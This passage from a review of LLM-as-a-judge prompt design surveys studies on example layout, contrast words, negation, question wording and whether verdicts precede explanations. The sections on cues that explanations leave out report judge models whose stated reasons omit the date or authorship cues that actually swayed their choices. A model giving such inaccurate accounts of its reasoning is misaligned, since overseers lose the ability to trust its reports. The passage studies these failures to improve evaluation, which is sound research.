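No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of the layout, balance or order of examples on the strongest judges of 2026. But a few studies of recent models include examples, and their results suggest that newer judges are still sensitive to the prompt.

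Besides GPT-4o, Gurin Schleifer and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 with ten balanced examples per criterion. GPT-5.2 was no better than GPT-4o with the same number of examples. Claude was the most accurate of the three on a question about smoking, disagreeing with the expert on an average of 0.9 criteria out of ten, but it disagreed on 3.9 on a similar question about anaemia. It was far too lenient on the anaemia question, marking an average of 5.6 criteria as met in answers that met none. The examples were drawn at random, but each criterion had its own set, so one unlucky set could not explain errors on so many criteria. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues do not identify the cause.

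*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) reports that sample essays changed the overall level of models' marks, but not how well the marks ranked students' work. Five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, marked 55 scripts of five short physics essays each. Without samples, the models marked more harshly than humans and with a wider spread. With marked samples, their average came close to the human average, and their spread became narrower than the human one.

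But the correlation between the models' rankings and the human rankings stayed near zero. The models had evidently learned from the samples what marks to give, but not which essays deserved them. A weak relation is still possible, because with 55 scripts a measured correlation of zero has a 95% interval of about −0.27 to 0.27. Human markers also disagree about essays, which limits how high the correlation could be. This experiment varied whether the prompt contained samples, not how they were laid out.

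The study by Vaugrante and Hagendorff uses the most recent models, with ten judges that include GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. Its longer prompts combine examples with detailed instructions, so the results don't isolate the effect of the examples. These prompts shifted the judges' errors toward being too strict, without changing accuracy much. The instructions may be the main reason, because in the Ljubljana study a rubric made judges stricter, while examples made them more lenient.

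The shift toward strictness was also small in absolute terms. The judges checked 600 answers to very hard questions against the correct answers and were right 96.5% of the time on average, which leaves about 21 errors. A drop of 28.9 percentage points in the share of errors that were false accepts is therefore only about six answers in 600. In the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, changing the label balance changed the number of accepted answers by about 60 in 200. The newer judges' true accuracy may be somewhat lower than 96.5%, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff counted the judges' own verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed.

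Prompt design mattered more where the right answer was less clear. When the same models rated how toxic a sentence was on a scale from 1 to 7, the most detailed prompts, which included examples, reduced the average gap between the models' mean rating and the human mean from 0.21 to 0.12 points. When the models rated sentiment, on which people agreed more, their agreement with human ratings was almost the same with every prompt.

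## Contrast words and other wording effects

Zhang and colleagues advise designers to keep "but" and "however" out of the first half of an example's explanation. These words signal that what follows contrasts with what came before. "The answer is short and accurate" and "The answer is short but accurate" state the same two facts, but the second also implies that shortness is a drawback. Readers can even use the contrast to guess at the meaning of an unknown word. If an answer is "florp but accurate", being florp is probably a fault. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) examines what language models infer about unfamiliar things from words such as "but" and "although".

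In a grader's explanation, "but" often introduces a fault, because many graders mention an answer's merits first. It can also introduce a merit ("The tone is stiff, but the answer meets every requirement"), so the word alone doesn't settle the verdict. Its position matters too. Here are two invented explanations of the same failing answer:

> The user asks for the garage's address and its opening hours. The answer gives the address but not the opening hours.

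> However, the answer is incomplete. It gives the address and leaves out the opening hours.

In the first explanation, "but" is a fair summary of a finding, since the judge has by then listed both requirements and checked one of them. In the second, "However" has nothing to contrast with and signals a fault before the judge has written anything about the answer. The ByteDance rule permits the first explanation because its "but" comes in the second half.

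### Weight on the word alone

A model has learned a shortcut if it reacts to "but" regardless of what the word connects. In *LS-Tree*, Chen and Jordan (2019) looked for this shortcut in classifiers trained to label film and business reviews as positive or negative. They tested a simple linear model and three neural networks, including BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text. They also counted "not" as a contrast word because it reverses the sentiment of the words around it.

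The method blanks out everything except one word and measures how much the classifier's output differs from its output on an empty text. It also scores the phrase containing the word, roughly by how much the phrase's effect differs from the combined effects of its parts. A high score for the phrase means the classifier is responding to the contrast, as it should, while a high score for the word alone means it treats the word itself as praise or criticism. The table gives BERT's scores, where 1 is the average over all words and phrases.

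| Word | Film sentences: alone | In its phrase | Film reviews: alone | In its phrase | Yelp reviews: alone | In its phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 4.38 | 1.71 | 2.06 | 1.62 | 2.11 | 1.38 |
| but | 1.76 | 2.15 | 1.80 | 3.39 | 0.66 | 2.45 |
| yet | 3.12 | 1.67 | 1.15 | 1.64 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| though | 3.27 | 1.53 | 2.06 | 1.37 | 0.95 | 1.34 |
| although | 3.26 | 1.74 | 2.12 | 1.74 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

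Chen and Jordan write that all the models gave high scores to adversatives on their own, perhaps because words such as "not" are unevenly spread between positive and negative reviews. Their figures support this for "not", which scored above average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, while "but" did so in only 5. In the three neural networks, phrases with "but" scored at least 1.5 on every dataset, so these models mostly responded to what the word connected.

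The scores measure the strength of a reaction, not its direction, so they do not show that "but" pushed a classifier toward "negative". One film review in the data, "Funny but perilously slight", is labeled positive although it ends on a fault, and BERT classified it correctly.

### Negation as a label cue

The evidence for negation is stronger and comes from datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Crowd workers built these datasets by reading a sentence and writing one that must be true, one that might be true and one that must be false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the originals. It should have done no better than guessing, but it was right 67% of the time on one dataset, SNLI, where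 always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. On a second, MultiNLI, it scored 52% to 54%, against 35%.

Words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of a contradiction, since the easiest way to write a false sentence is to negate a true one. The connective "because" was a sign of the "might be true" label, as workers often added a cause that the original sentence did not mention.

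Gururangan and colleagues measured these links with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word},\text{label})=\log\frac{p(\text{word},\text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}=\log\frac{p(\text{label}\mid\text{word})}{p(\text{label})}.$$

A score of zero means there is no link between the word or phrase and the label. With three equally common labels, the maximum is $\log 3\approx 1.10$, for a word or phrase that occurs with only one of them. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found that "nobody is" reaches this maximum in SNLI. It occurs 1,784 times in the training data, always in examples labeled as contradictions. Examples containing "no one" have that label 93% of the time.

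This measure is less informative for a judge's examples because there are so few of them. In the mismatched refusal prompt, "However" and "declines" both occur only in the failing example and both have the highest possible score, though only "declines" describes the actual fault. Counting cannot distinguish the two, so the designer has to decide which words are relevant to the verdict.

The workers also seem to have copied the wording of their instructions. The SNLI guidelines illustrated the three labels with sentences about dogs in a field. The true sentence included "animals outdoors", and the one that might be true included "to catch a stick". "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of a true sentence, and purpose clauses became a sign of one that might be true. Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers. If so, people picked up incidental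 wording from a single worked example, much as Zhang and colleagues believe GPT-4 did.

Deleting a suspicious word can create a new cue. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in sentences with the other two labels. They suggest balancing such words across labels instead. Similarly, if a designer removed "however" from the failing explanations but left it in a passing one, the word would become a sign of a pass. Using contrast words in both kinds of explanation might work as well as avoiding them in both, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

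Román Jaimes tested balancing on a small classifier. A language model rewrote the original sentences so that the same worker-written sentence had one label in one pair and a different label in another. Further training on these pairs and ordinary data raised the share of pairs in which the classifier got both labels right from 63.5% to 81.0%. Its accuracy on ordinary items fell slightly, from 89.4% to 88.4%.

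All these classifiers learned from thousands of labelled texts, whereas a judge may see fewer than ten examples in its prompt. Evidence that modern language models use such word patterns is also weaker. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work in which BERT used the word "not" to choose answers in a test of argument comprehension. They also studied 19 benchmarks and found that, on some, simple classifiers could predict many answers from word patterns. Several language models did better on the questions these classifiers got right, but this result was inconsistent, and Pacchiardi and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

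Negation can also appear in the criterion a judge applies. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of each criterion, without the graded answer. The classifiers beat chance, and criteria containing negations tended to receive negative verdicts. An ideal judge could show the same pattern, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. The researchers therefore also reversed the meaning of criteria while keeping the answers fixed, which should reverse the verdicts. The judge, a small Qwen model, changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one set of answers and 32.2% for another. Some of these failures may be due to faulty reversals, since another small model wrote the reversed criteria.

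### Asking whether a property holds or does not hold

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 judges whether a text had some property, such as being toxic, and separately whether it lacked that property. A consistent judge would answer yes to one question and no to the other. The prompts contained no examples, so the experiment tests the effect of the question's wording, not the wording of few-shot examples.

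In the four tasks, judges decided whether an answer was truthful, whether a response gave usable help toward a prohibited goal (jailbreak detection), whether a text was toxic, and whether a sentence was grammatical. The table shows the percentage of items on which judges gave the same answer to both questions, averaged over the models in each row with equal weight.

| Judges | Truthfulness | Jailbreak detection | Toxicity | Grammar | All four tasks |
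|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 4 models | 27.6 | 33.5 | 11.9 | 32.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen, 6 models | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 13.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT, 4 models | 7.2 | 9.8 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| All 14 models | 25.1 | 25.5 | 17.6 | 17.0 | 21.3 |
| LLaMA, the two 70B models | 13.7 | 6.4 | 3.0 | 8.6 | 7.9 |
| Qwen, the 72B model | 9.3 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 7.0 |

Most of the gap between families comes from model size. The LLaMA and Qwen groups include models with one to three billion parameters, which contradicted themselves on about half of the items or more. The largest models in both families were nearly as consistent as the GPT models. The mid-sized Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 70.9% of the toxicity items but only 4.3% of the grammar items.

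When they contradicted themselves, LLaMA models tended to answer yes to both questions and GPT models tended to answer no to both, while Qwen models varied. The published averages imply that GPT-5 answered no to both in about four out of five of its contradictions, and that LLaMA 3.3 70B answered yes to both in about the same share. A change of wording could therefore make one judge stricter and another more lenient.

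Randomness explains little of this, at least for GPT-5-mini, the steadiest judge. When Hwang and colleagues gave it the same question three times, its answers disagreed on 0.8% of items, compared with 5.7% when they reversed the question. They did not run this check on the other judges.

Requiring the judges to write a one-sentence reason before answering did not prevent contradictions. In one case, GPT-5 answered yes when asked whether a response about designing a violent video game gave concrete guidance, citing specific design elements. It also answered yes when asked whether the response avoided giving such guidance, saying the description was too generic.

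Such a contradiction can arise in several ways. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that a model may be drawn to the word "yes" or "no", to whichever option the prompt lists first, or to affirming a statement whatever the words for doing so. Huang separated these by asking ten models whether they approved or opposed actions in moral dilemmas, with the options in both orders. If $d_{\text{yes first}}$ and $d_{\text{no first}}$ are the biases measured with each order, on a scale from −1 (toward no) to 1 (toward yes), then

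$$\text{word bias}=\tfrac12\,(d_{\text{yes first}}+d_{\text{no first}}),\qquad \text{position bias}=\tfrac12\,(d_{\text{yes first}}-d_{\text{no first}}).$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, the bias was −0.91 with "yes" first and −0.49 with "no" first. That is a word bias of −0.70 and a position bias of −0.21, so most of the effect came from the word "no". GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no bias in the same test, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and varied what they stood for, it strongly preferred the affirmative verdict (0.42). These models were giving moral opinions, not grading. But Hwang and colleagues' judges also had to answer yes or no, with "yes" always listed first, so we can't tell from their results which of these biases was responsible.

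Rewording a question without reversing it also changes verdicts. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges pairs of instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, even after allowing for each judge's inconsistency on identical prompts. The loss was largest for ratings from 1 to 5. Some of the inconsistency that Hwang and colleagues found may therefore come from rewording in general rather than from negation.

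Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, tested whether rewording a criterion with a negation, while keeping its meaning the same, changes judges' verdicts. Six low-cost judges checked whether a counsellor had, for example, summarised the conversation at the end. Each criterion had a direct version and a negated version. The judges gave different verdicts for the two versions in 12.1% of cases in English and 14.1% in Korean. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had given a summary, but wrongly ruled that this violated the negated criterion.

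Giving judges from different companies one satisfying and one violating example raised their agreement with each other on negated criteria from a kappa of 0.78 to 0.85 in English and from 0.51 to 0.56 in Korean. The study had no human labels, so it does not show whether the verdicts became more accurate.

These findings suggest that restating the criterion in every example, as ByteDance did, may be risky when the restatement contains a negation. A judge could apply ByteDance's restatement for refusals ("must not overtly refuse") backwards. A positive version ("The response must attempt to answer the question") would avoid that risk.

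### Brief and polished explanations

Only one of the studies in this section rewrote the explanations in a judge's examples. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) asked whether language models could replace a legal expert in one task. The expert read only selected passages from European Court of Human Rights cases and decided whether each set supported the finding that the state had violated a right, and whether it was sufficient to establish the violation. Two automatic methods and a second expert had each selected passages from the same ten cases, which made 30 documents.

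Three open models then judged the same documents under three conditions: without examples, with four examples containing the expert's brief comments, and with four examples containing a polished version of those comments. One of the brief comments was "Random words, rationales do not make any sense at all." The table shows each judge's agreement with the expert, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Question | No examples | Brief comments | Polished comments |
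|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Sufficient? | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| | Supports? | −0.23 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Sufficient? | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| | Supports? | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Sufficient? | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| | Supports? | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

Polishing the comments made almost no difference on sufficiency and lowered agreement slightly on support. But the figures are very uncertain, and Gemma's score of 0.20 on sufficiency, for instance, has a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.53. Namazov and colleagues warn that results from 30 documents can only suggest a direction and that the agreement scores are unreliable. A moderate benefit or harm from polishing could easily go unnoticed in a sample this small.

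Polishing the comments may have made the judges agree more with one another. On sufficiency, the kappa between Mixtral and Gemma rose from 0.52 with brief comments to 0.87 with polished ones, and the other two pairs of judges also agreed more. But on support, the kappa between Gemma and Llama fell from 0.52 to 0.17. The intervals around these figures are also wide, and although the judges agreed more with one another on sufficiency, they did not agree more with the expert.

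The judges' own explanations show clearer signs of imitation. When the prompt contained polished examples, all three judges wrote of one document that the passages "do not provide sufficient information to establish" a connection to the relevant article of the European Convention on Human Rights. None used this phrase with brief examples or no examples, so it probably came from the polished comments. All three reached the same verdict on that document in every version of the prompt, so the examples changed the wording of the explanations but not the verdict.

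This comparison does not support Zhang and colleagues' complaint that short, informal explanations lead a judge to decide too quickly, but it is a poor test of it. The required format put the verdict before the explanation, so a fuller explanation could not help the judge reach its verdict. Polishing also changed the comments for passing and failing examples alike, so the experiment did not test the effect of a difference in wording between them.

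No study found for this review, including the ByteDance comparison, changes only the contrast words in a judge's examples. The advice to avoid "but" and "however" is a plausible precaution, but nobody has measured its separate effect.

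## Whether the verdict comes before the explanation

Zhang and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 sometimes produced a verdict first and then reasons to fit it. If so, asking for reasons before the verdict protects less against a shortcut in the examples than it seems to.

### Three versions of the claim

The claim can mean three different things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Version | What happens | Evidence needed |
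|---|---|---|
| Opening words | The first few words of the explanation make one verdict nearly certain | Changing those words, with the graded answer fixed, changes the verdict |
| Internal state | The model's internal activity fixes the verdict before it writes anything | Altering that activity changes the verdict, but altering or removing the explanation does not |
| Omission | Something irrelevant sways the verdict, and the explanation leaves it out | Changing the irrelevant thing changes the verdict, and the explanation gives other reasons |

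Suppose the judge with the mismatched refusal prompt flags the borderline reply about oil changes, and its explanation begins with "However". If it would have passed the reply had the explanation begun with "The", the opening word determined the verdict. If it would have flagged the reply after either word, its internal state may have determined the verdict before the explanation began. If the mismatched examples changed the verdict but the explanation mentions only the advice to check the handbook, the explanation omits a cause.

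The opening-words and internal-state versions differ on whether the written text affects the verdict. If the opening words decide the verdict, ByteDance's advice to rewrite the openings should help. If the verdict is fixed before the model writes its first word, new openings could help only by changing how the model reads its examples. Omission is compatible with either version, and also with a judge that reaches its verdict by reasoning.

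The probability of the verdict word doesn't reliably show when the judge decided. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a judge that fills in a reasoning field and then a verdict field. The reasoning already commits the judge to a verdict, so the verdict word only repeats it. This would be true whether the judge decided in the first word of its explanation or the last sentence. Telling these cases apart requires a test partway through the explanation, which none of the experiments below includes. The hypothesis that the judge decides in its opening words, which is closest to what Zhang and colleagues proposed, is therefore the least tested.

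### Cues that explanations leave out

The evidence for omission is much stronger. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) added false information about the origin of two answers and asked a judge to choose the better one. The cues gave each answer either a date (1950 or 2025) or a source (human, expert, language model or unknown). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each judged 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of questions asking for simple explanations, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark.

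The researchers then swapped the cues and left the texts alone. For dates, they measured

$$\text{shift}=P(\text{choose 1}\mid \text{1 new, 2 old})-P(\text{choose 1}\mid \text{1 old, 2 new}).$$

GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when it was presented as new and 42% when it was presented as old, a shift of 30 points. Gemini's shift on the same pairs was 16 points. On stories, Gemini chose the first one 83% of the time when the cues labeled it human-written and the other machine-written, and 61% when the cues were reversed. Some of the other shifts were only 3 to 7 points, which could be chance with 100 pairs. The measure can also understate the effect, because verdicts that change in opposite directions cancel out.

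None of the judges' explanations mentioned the cues. They gave reasons such as clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, used six judges and added cues about the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. GPT-4o's shifts for dates are identical in the two papers, so the follow-up probably reuses some of the earlier runs. The table shows the results for dates and education on the LitBench stories. Positive shifts favour the new story or the educated author.

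| Judge | Date: shift (points) | Date: explanations mentioning it | Education: shift (points) | Education: explanations mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

The paper's title is too strong, because two judges often mentioned the cues on ELI5. Gemma's explanations mentioned the dates 46% of the time and education 58% of the time, compared with 57% and 76% for Qwen. The dates still shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points, respectively. Gender had little effect on any judge, and no explanation mentioned it.

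A judge may also mention a feature that had little influence on its verdict. On ELI5, Qwen referred to the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but swapping the ethnicities moved its choices by only 3 points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may repeat a hint in order to reject it, or repeat it and then reason independently. The study therefore used a language model to look for explicit statements that the hint had affected the answer. Such statements are hard to detect automatically, and human annotations confirmed only 36% of those flagged by gpt-oss-20b, compared with 80% of those flagged by GPT-4o.

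Both studies of judges asked for the choice first and the reason second, so the explanations could not have influenced the choices. The results therefore don't show whether a judge that reasons first has already decided. The prompt also asked why the chosen response was better, which encourages comments on its quality. "Because it is from 2025" would be an odd answer to that question, even if the date had swayed the judge.

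Reading a judge's explanations is a weak check for bias caused by layout. Cues placed right beside the compared texts rarely came up in these judges' explanations. A pattern in the few-shot examples, such as every failing example beginning with "However", would probably come up even less often, though neither study tested cues in few-shot examples.

### Separating the decision from the rationale

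A cue may change the reasons a judge gives even when it does not change the verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tried to measure both effects. They had five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each compare 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the tests, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

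The texts stayed fixed while the labels changed. In the "blind" condition, the judge saw no labels. In the "truth" condition, the first summary was labeled "LLM" and the second "TradML", for an older extraction method, although in the paraphrased pairs only the first label was accurate. The "flip" condition reversed the labels, and the "placebo" condition used credible but uninformative ones. In a fifth condition, the judge gave a verdict with flipped labels, then saw the "true" labels and could revise its verdict.

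They also compared three prompts. The first asked for a verdict and a brief explanation, and the second added four criteria to consider. The third, called Proof-Before-Preference, made the judge write notes on each criterion with quotations as evidence, then score the summaries from those notes alone, and only then choose. The paper describes the criteria prompt as asking for notes and scores before the verdict, but the printed template puts the verdict first, so only Proof-Before-Preference clearly makes the judge write something before it decides.

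The table averages the published counts over the five judges.

| Prompt | Result | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | Chose summary 1 | 51% | 92% | 86% | 76% |
| | Tie | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Criteria listed | Chose summary 1 | 14% | 79% | 78% | 58% |
| | Tie | 76% | 14% | 14% | 16% |
| Evidence first | Chose summary 1 | 5% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| | Tie | 89% | 89% | 89% | 89% |

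Adding labels clearly changed the verdicts under the first two prompts, but it is less clear that the judges chose according to the labels' content. If they had preferred whichever summary was labeled "LLM", reversing the labels should have moved their choices to the second summary, but they still mostly chose the first. The paper contradicts itself here, describing the results with reversed labels in one place as resistance to the misleading labels and in another as following them. The mere presence of labels may have led the judges to stop calling ties or splitting their choices evenly, and something else about the first summary may have led them to choose it.

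The revision test is similarly hard to interpret. With the direct prompt, judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after seeing the "true" labels. Yet Mistral 7B, which changed 76%, had chosen the first summary every time in both the truth and the flip conditions. Being asked again may have prompted the change, and the test had no control in which the judge reconsidered without new labels.

To isolate the rationale, Tapwal and colleagues took only the comparisons in which the verdict was the same with and without the labels. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning (an embedding) and computed the distance between the two explanations $x$ and $y$ as

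$$\delta(x,y)=\frac{1-\cos(x,y)}{2}.$$

The average distance between explanations was 0.75 to 0.81, which the paper presents as evidence that the judges' explanations changed substantially while their verdicts stayed the same. These figures seem too high, because 0 means identical and 0.5 means unrelated on this scale, so two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts would be further apart than unrelated ones. An error in calculation or reporting seems more likely than a real effect of that size.

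A second measure was whether each explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label or of the other one. Mistral's explanations were closer to the favoured label about 43% of the time, Llama's 25% to 35%, and the other judges' 10% or less. Because all of these rates are below half, they are weak evidence that the judges adapted their reasons to the labels.

Making one summary wordier without adding content gave more plausible results. With the direct prompt, the added words moved 4% to 11% of verdicts toward the longer summary, and 30% to 55% of explanations contained language that fitted the change, such as praise for detail. With the evidence-first prompt, the added words moved at most 2% of verdicts, and 15% to 26% of explanations contained such language.

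The results from the evidence-first prompt are the most relevant to whether reasoning before the verdict helps. The labels hardly changed the mix of verdicts under this prompt, and the high rate of ties agreed with the human check. In the revision test, judges changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts, far fewer than with the direct prompt. But a judge that calls nearly everything a tie will look stable whatever the labels are, and the paper does not report whether judges using this prompt could still pick out a clearly better summary. The prompt also split the work into separate steps, so the benefit may not come from the order alone.

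### A shared judgment inside the model

Testing the internal-state version requires looking inside the model, commonly with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from the model's internal activity. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, found that after a model had written only a few tokens of reasoning, probes could predict whether its final answer would be correct. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites similar findings to argue that a decisive part of the computation often happens in the model's internal activity before it appears in the text.

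Even if a probe can predict early on that a model will answer correctly, the model may not have worked out its answer yet. The probe could simply be recognizing that the question is easy, much as a teacher can guess which exam questions a good student will get right. Neither work is about models used as judges.

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, distinguish three claims: that a probe can read some information from a judge's activity, that changing the activity changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information to decide. They provide evidence for the first two but not the third. On a benchmark where the better-looking answer is the worse one, 50 open judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, while probes trained on the same judges' activity reached 84.6%. The probes still reached 68.6% with the influence of length and eight other surface features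 removed, so a judge can contain information that would support the right verdict and still give the wrong one.

In 41 of these judges, they also copied activity from one run into another to see where this would reverse the verdict. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and copying first reversed the verdict at a median of 58% of the way through them. The verdict became directly readable only at about 91%. This shows the order of events across layers, but it doesn't show whether a judge decides before it writes its explanation.

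*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a judge produces its verdict. It examines why the same model can give conflicting verdicts when asked for different kinds of output. In its main example, Gemma 3 12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Both sentences described the same event, so a consistent judge should have rated them highly and answered "Yes", although a middling rating and a "No" don't strictly contradict each other.

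The study covered five models: Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B, and Llama 3.1 8B. They judged grammar, whether one sentence follows from another, sentence similarity, the quality of AI responses, and the sentiment of Yelp reviews. For each task, the researchers built pairs of prompts that deserved opposite ratings. They measured the model's response by its expected rating,

$$\text{EV}=\sum_r r\,P(\text{rating}=r),$$

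which takes account of every possible rating, not just the most probable one.

They then estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the difference in expected rating. If $S$ is the signal that a connection carries and $\nabla R$ is the sensitivity of the expected rating to the activity of the component that receives it, the estimate is roughly

$$(S_{\text{one prompt}}-S_{\text{other prompt}})\cdot\nabla R.$$

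A connection scores highly if its signal differs between the two prompts and the rating is sensitive to that difference. For the grammar task, Gemma 3 12B had about 1.46 million connections to check. To test the estimates, the researchers ran the model on one prompt while setting the highest-scoring connections to their values from the other. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, setting 200 or fewer connections this way recovered nearly all of the difference in rating.

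They then repeated the procedure with prompts asking for a category, such as yes or no. They call the part of the network used for both formats the Latent Evaluator, and the parts used for only one format Task Formatters. In Gemma 3 12B on the grammar task, they analysed 17 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. Three were used for both formats, nine only for ratings and five only for categories.

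Switching off the shared part made the models' ratings collapse. It also lowered their scores on tests of factual knowledge, but in four of the models the drop was usually smaller than the drop from switching off an equally large random set of components. The exception was Gemma 3 12B. Its accuracy on clinical questions fell from 79% to 18%, but only to about 56% on average after random removals, so the shared part of that model is evidently used for more than judging.

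To test whether the shared part carries the judgment, the researchers recorded its activity during a prompt that deserved five stars and inserted it into a yes-or-no prompt that would normally get "No". In Qwen 2.5 7B, the answer changed to the positive label in at least 99% of pairs on four tasks and 66% on the fifth. The change occurred in more than 50% of pairs in only two of the other 19 combinations of model and task with results.

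Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the Task Formatters, which they think respond to the shared signal in some cases but not in others. They acknowledge that the signal itself might depend on the format in those cases, but as evidence against this they cite other experiments in which adjusting a single direction of activity changed the output. The idea that a model forms a common judgment, which is then translated differently for different formats, is therefore well supported for one small model and plausible for the rest.

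If this is right, a verdict can change with the format even when the model's assessment has not. Comparing judges' reliability across formats would then partly measure how well each model converts its assessment into the required output. Examples can also affect the form of a judge's output, so mismatched layouts might interfere at the same late stage. The study did not test this, because it varied the requested output and not the layout of examples. The models also gave their ratings or labels without writing any reasons, so the shared signal cannot show what an explanation would have added.

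### Removing the explanation

If the internal state had already fixed the verdict, removing the explanation should make no difference. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this with 13 judges. The judges gave an explanation and then a verdict under the usual prompt, and only a verdict under the modified one. For each of 650 questions, each judge compared every pair among six answers, in both orders. The answers came from six models of differing ability in the easy set, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard set.

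The table shows how often a judge's verdict changed when the two answers swapped places, for seven of the judges and on average.

| Judge | Easy, with explanation | Easy, verdict only | Hard, with explanation | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 15.2% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
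| Qwen3 30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 13.3% | 19.1% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| Average of all 13 | 14.7% | 16.6% | 41.3% | 43.6% |

On the easy set, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent without an explanation. On the hard set, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent. Random variation explains few of the larger changes. When the researchers ran two of the Qwen judges ten times each, the overall rate typically varied by less than 0.3 percentage points.

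The results of Feng and colleagues only loosely fit their suggestion that weaker judges need the explanation on hard comparisons, while top models can do without it. GPT-4o mini, among the least consistent judges with explanations, improved without them, while Qwen3 30B got much worse even though it had started out more consistent than DeepSeek-V3. Some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, also reason before their visible reply, so the modified prompt may have removed only the visible part of their reasoning.

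These results count against the strongest form of the internal-state version, in which the explanation has no effect on the verdict. For many judges, writing the explanation changed the verdict, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. The accuracy that a small Qwen 3 model gained from reasoning first, mentioned earlier, is further evidence against that form. Neither result rules out the opening-words version, in which the text also affects the verdict. An explanation that begins with "However" could change the verdict a great deal without making it any better reasoned. A judge that used the same shortcut in both orders would also score well on this test.

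What the judge writes before its verdict also seems to matter. When Feng and colleagues had judges write grading criteria once for each question and then apply them to every pair of answers, inconsistency between the two orders fell by 16.1%. They think judges otherwise change their standards from one pair to the next. ByteDance's restated criterion may have helped GPT-4 similarly by keeping the standard fixed while the judge examined the answer.

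## Measuring the effect in a given judge

Anyone who runs a judge can test whether the formatting of its examples affects its verdicts. They need answers with reliable labels, the same examples in several formats, and a way to account for chance.

### The crossed design

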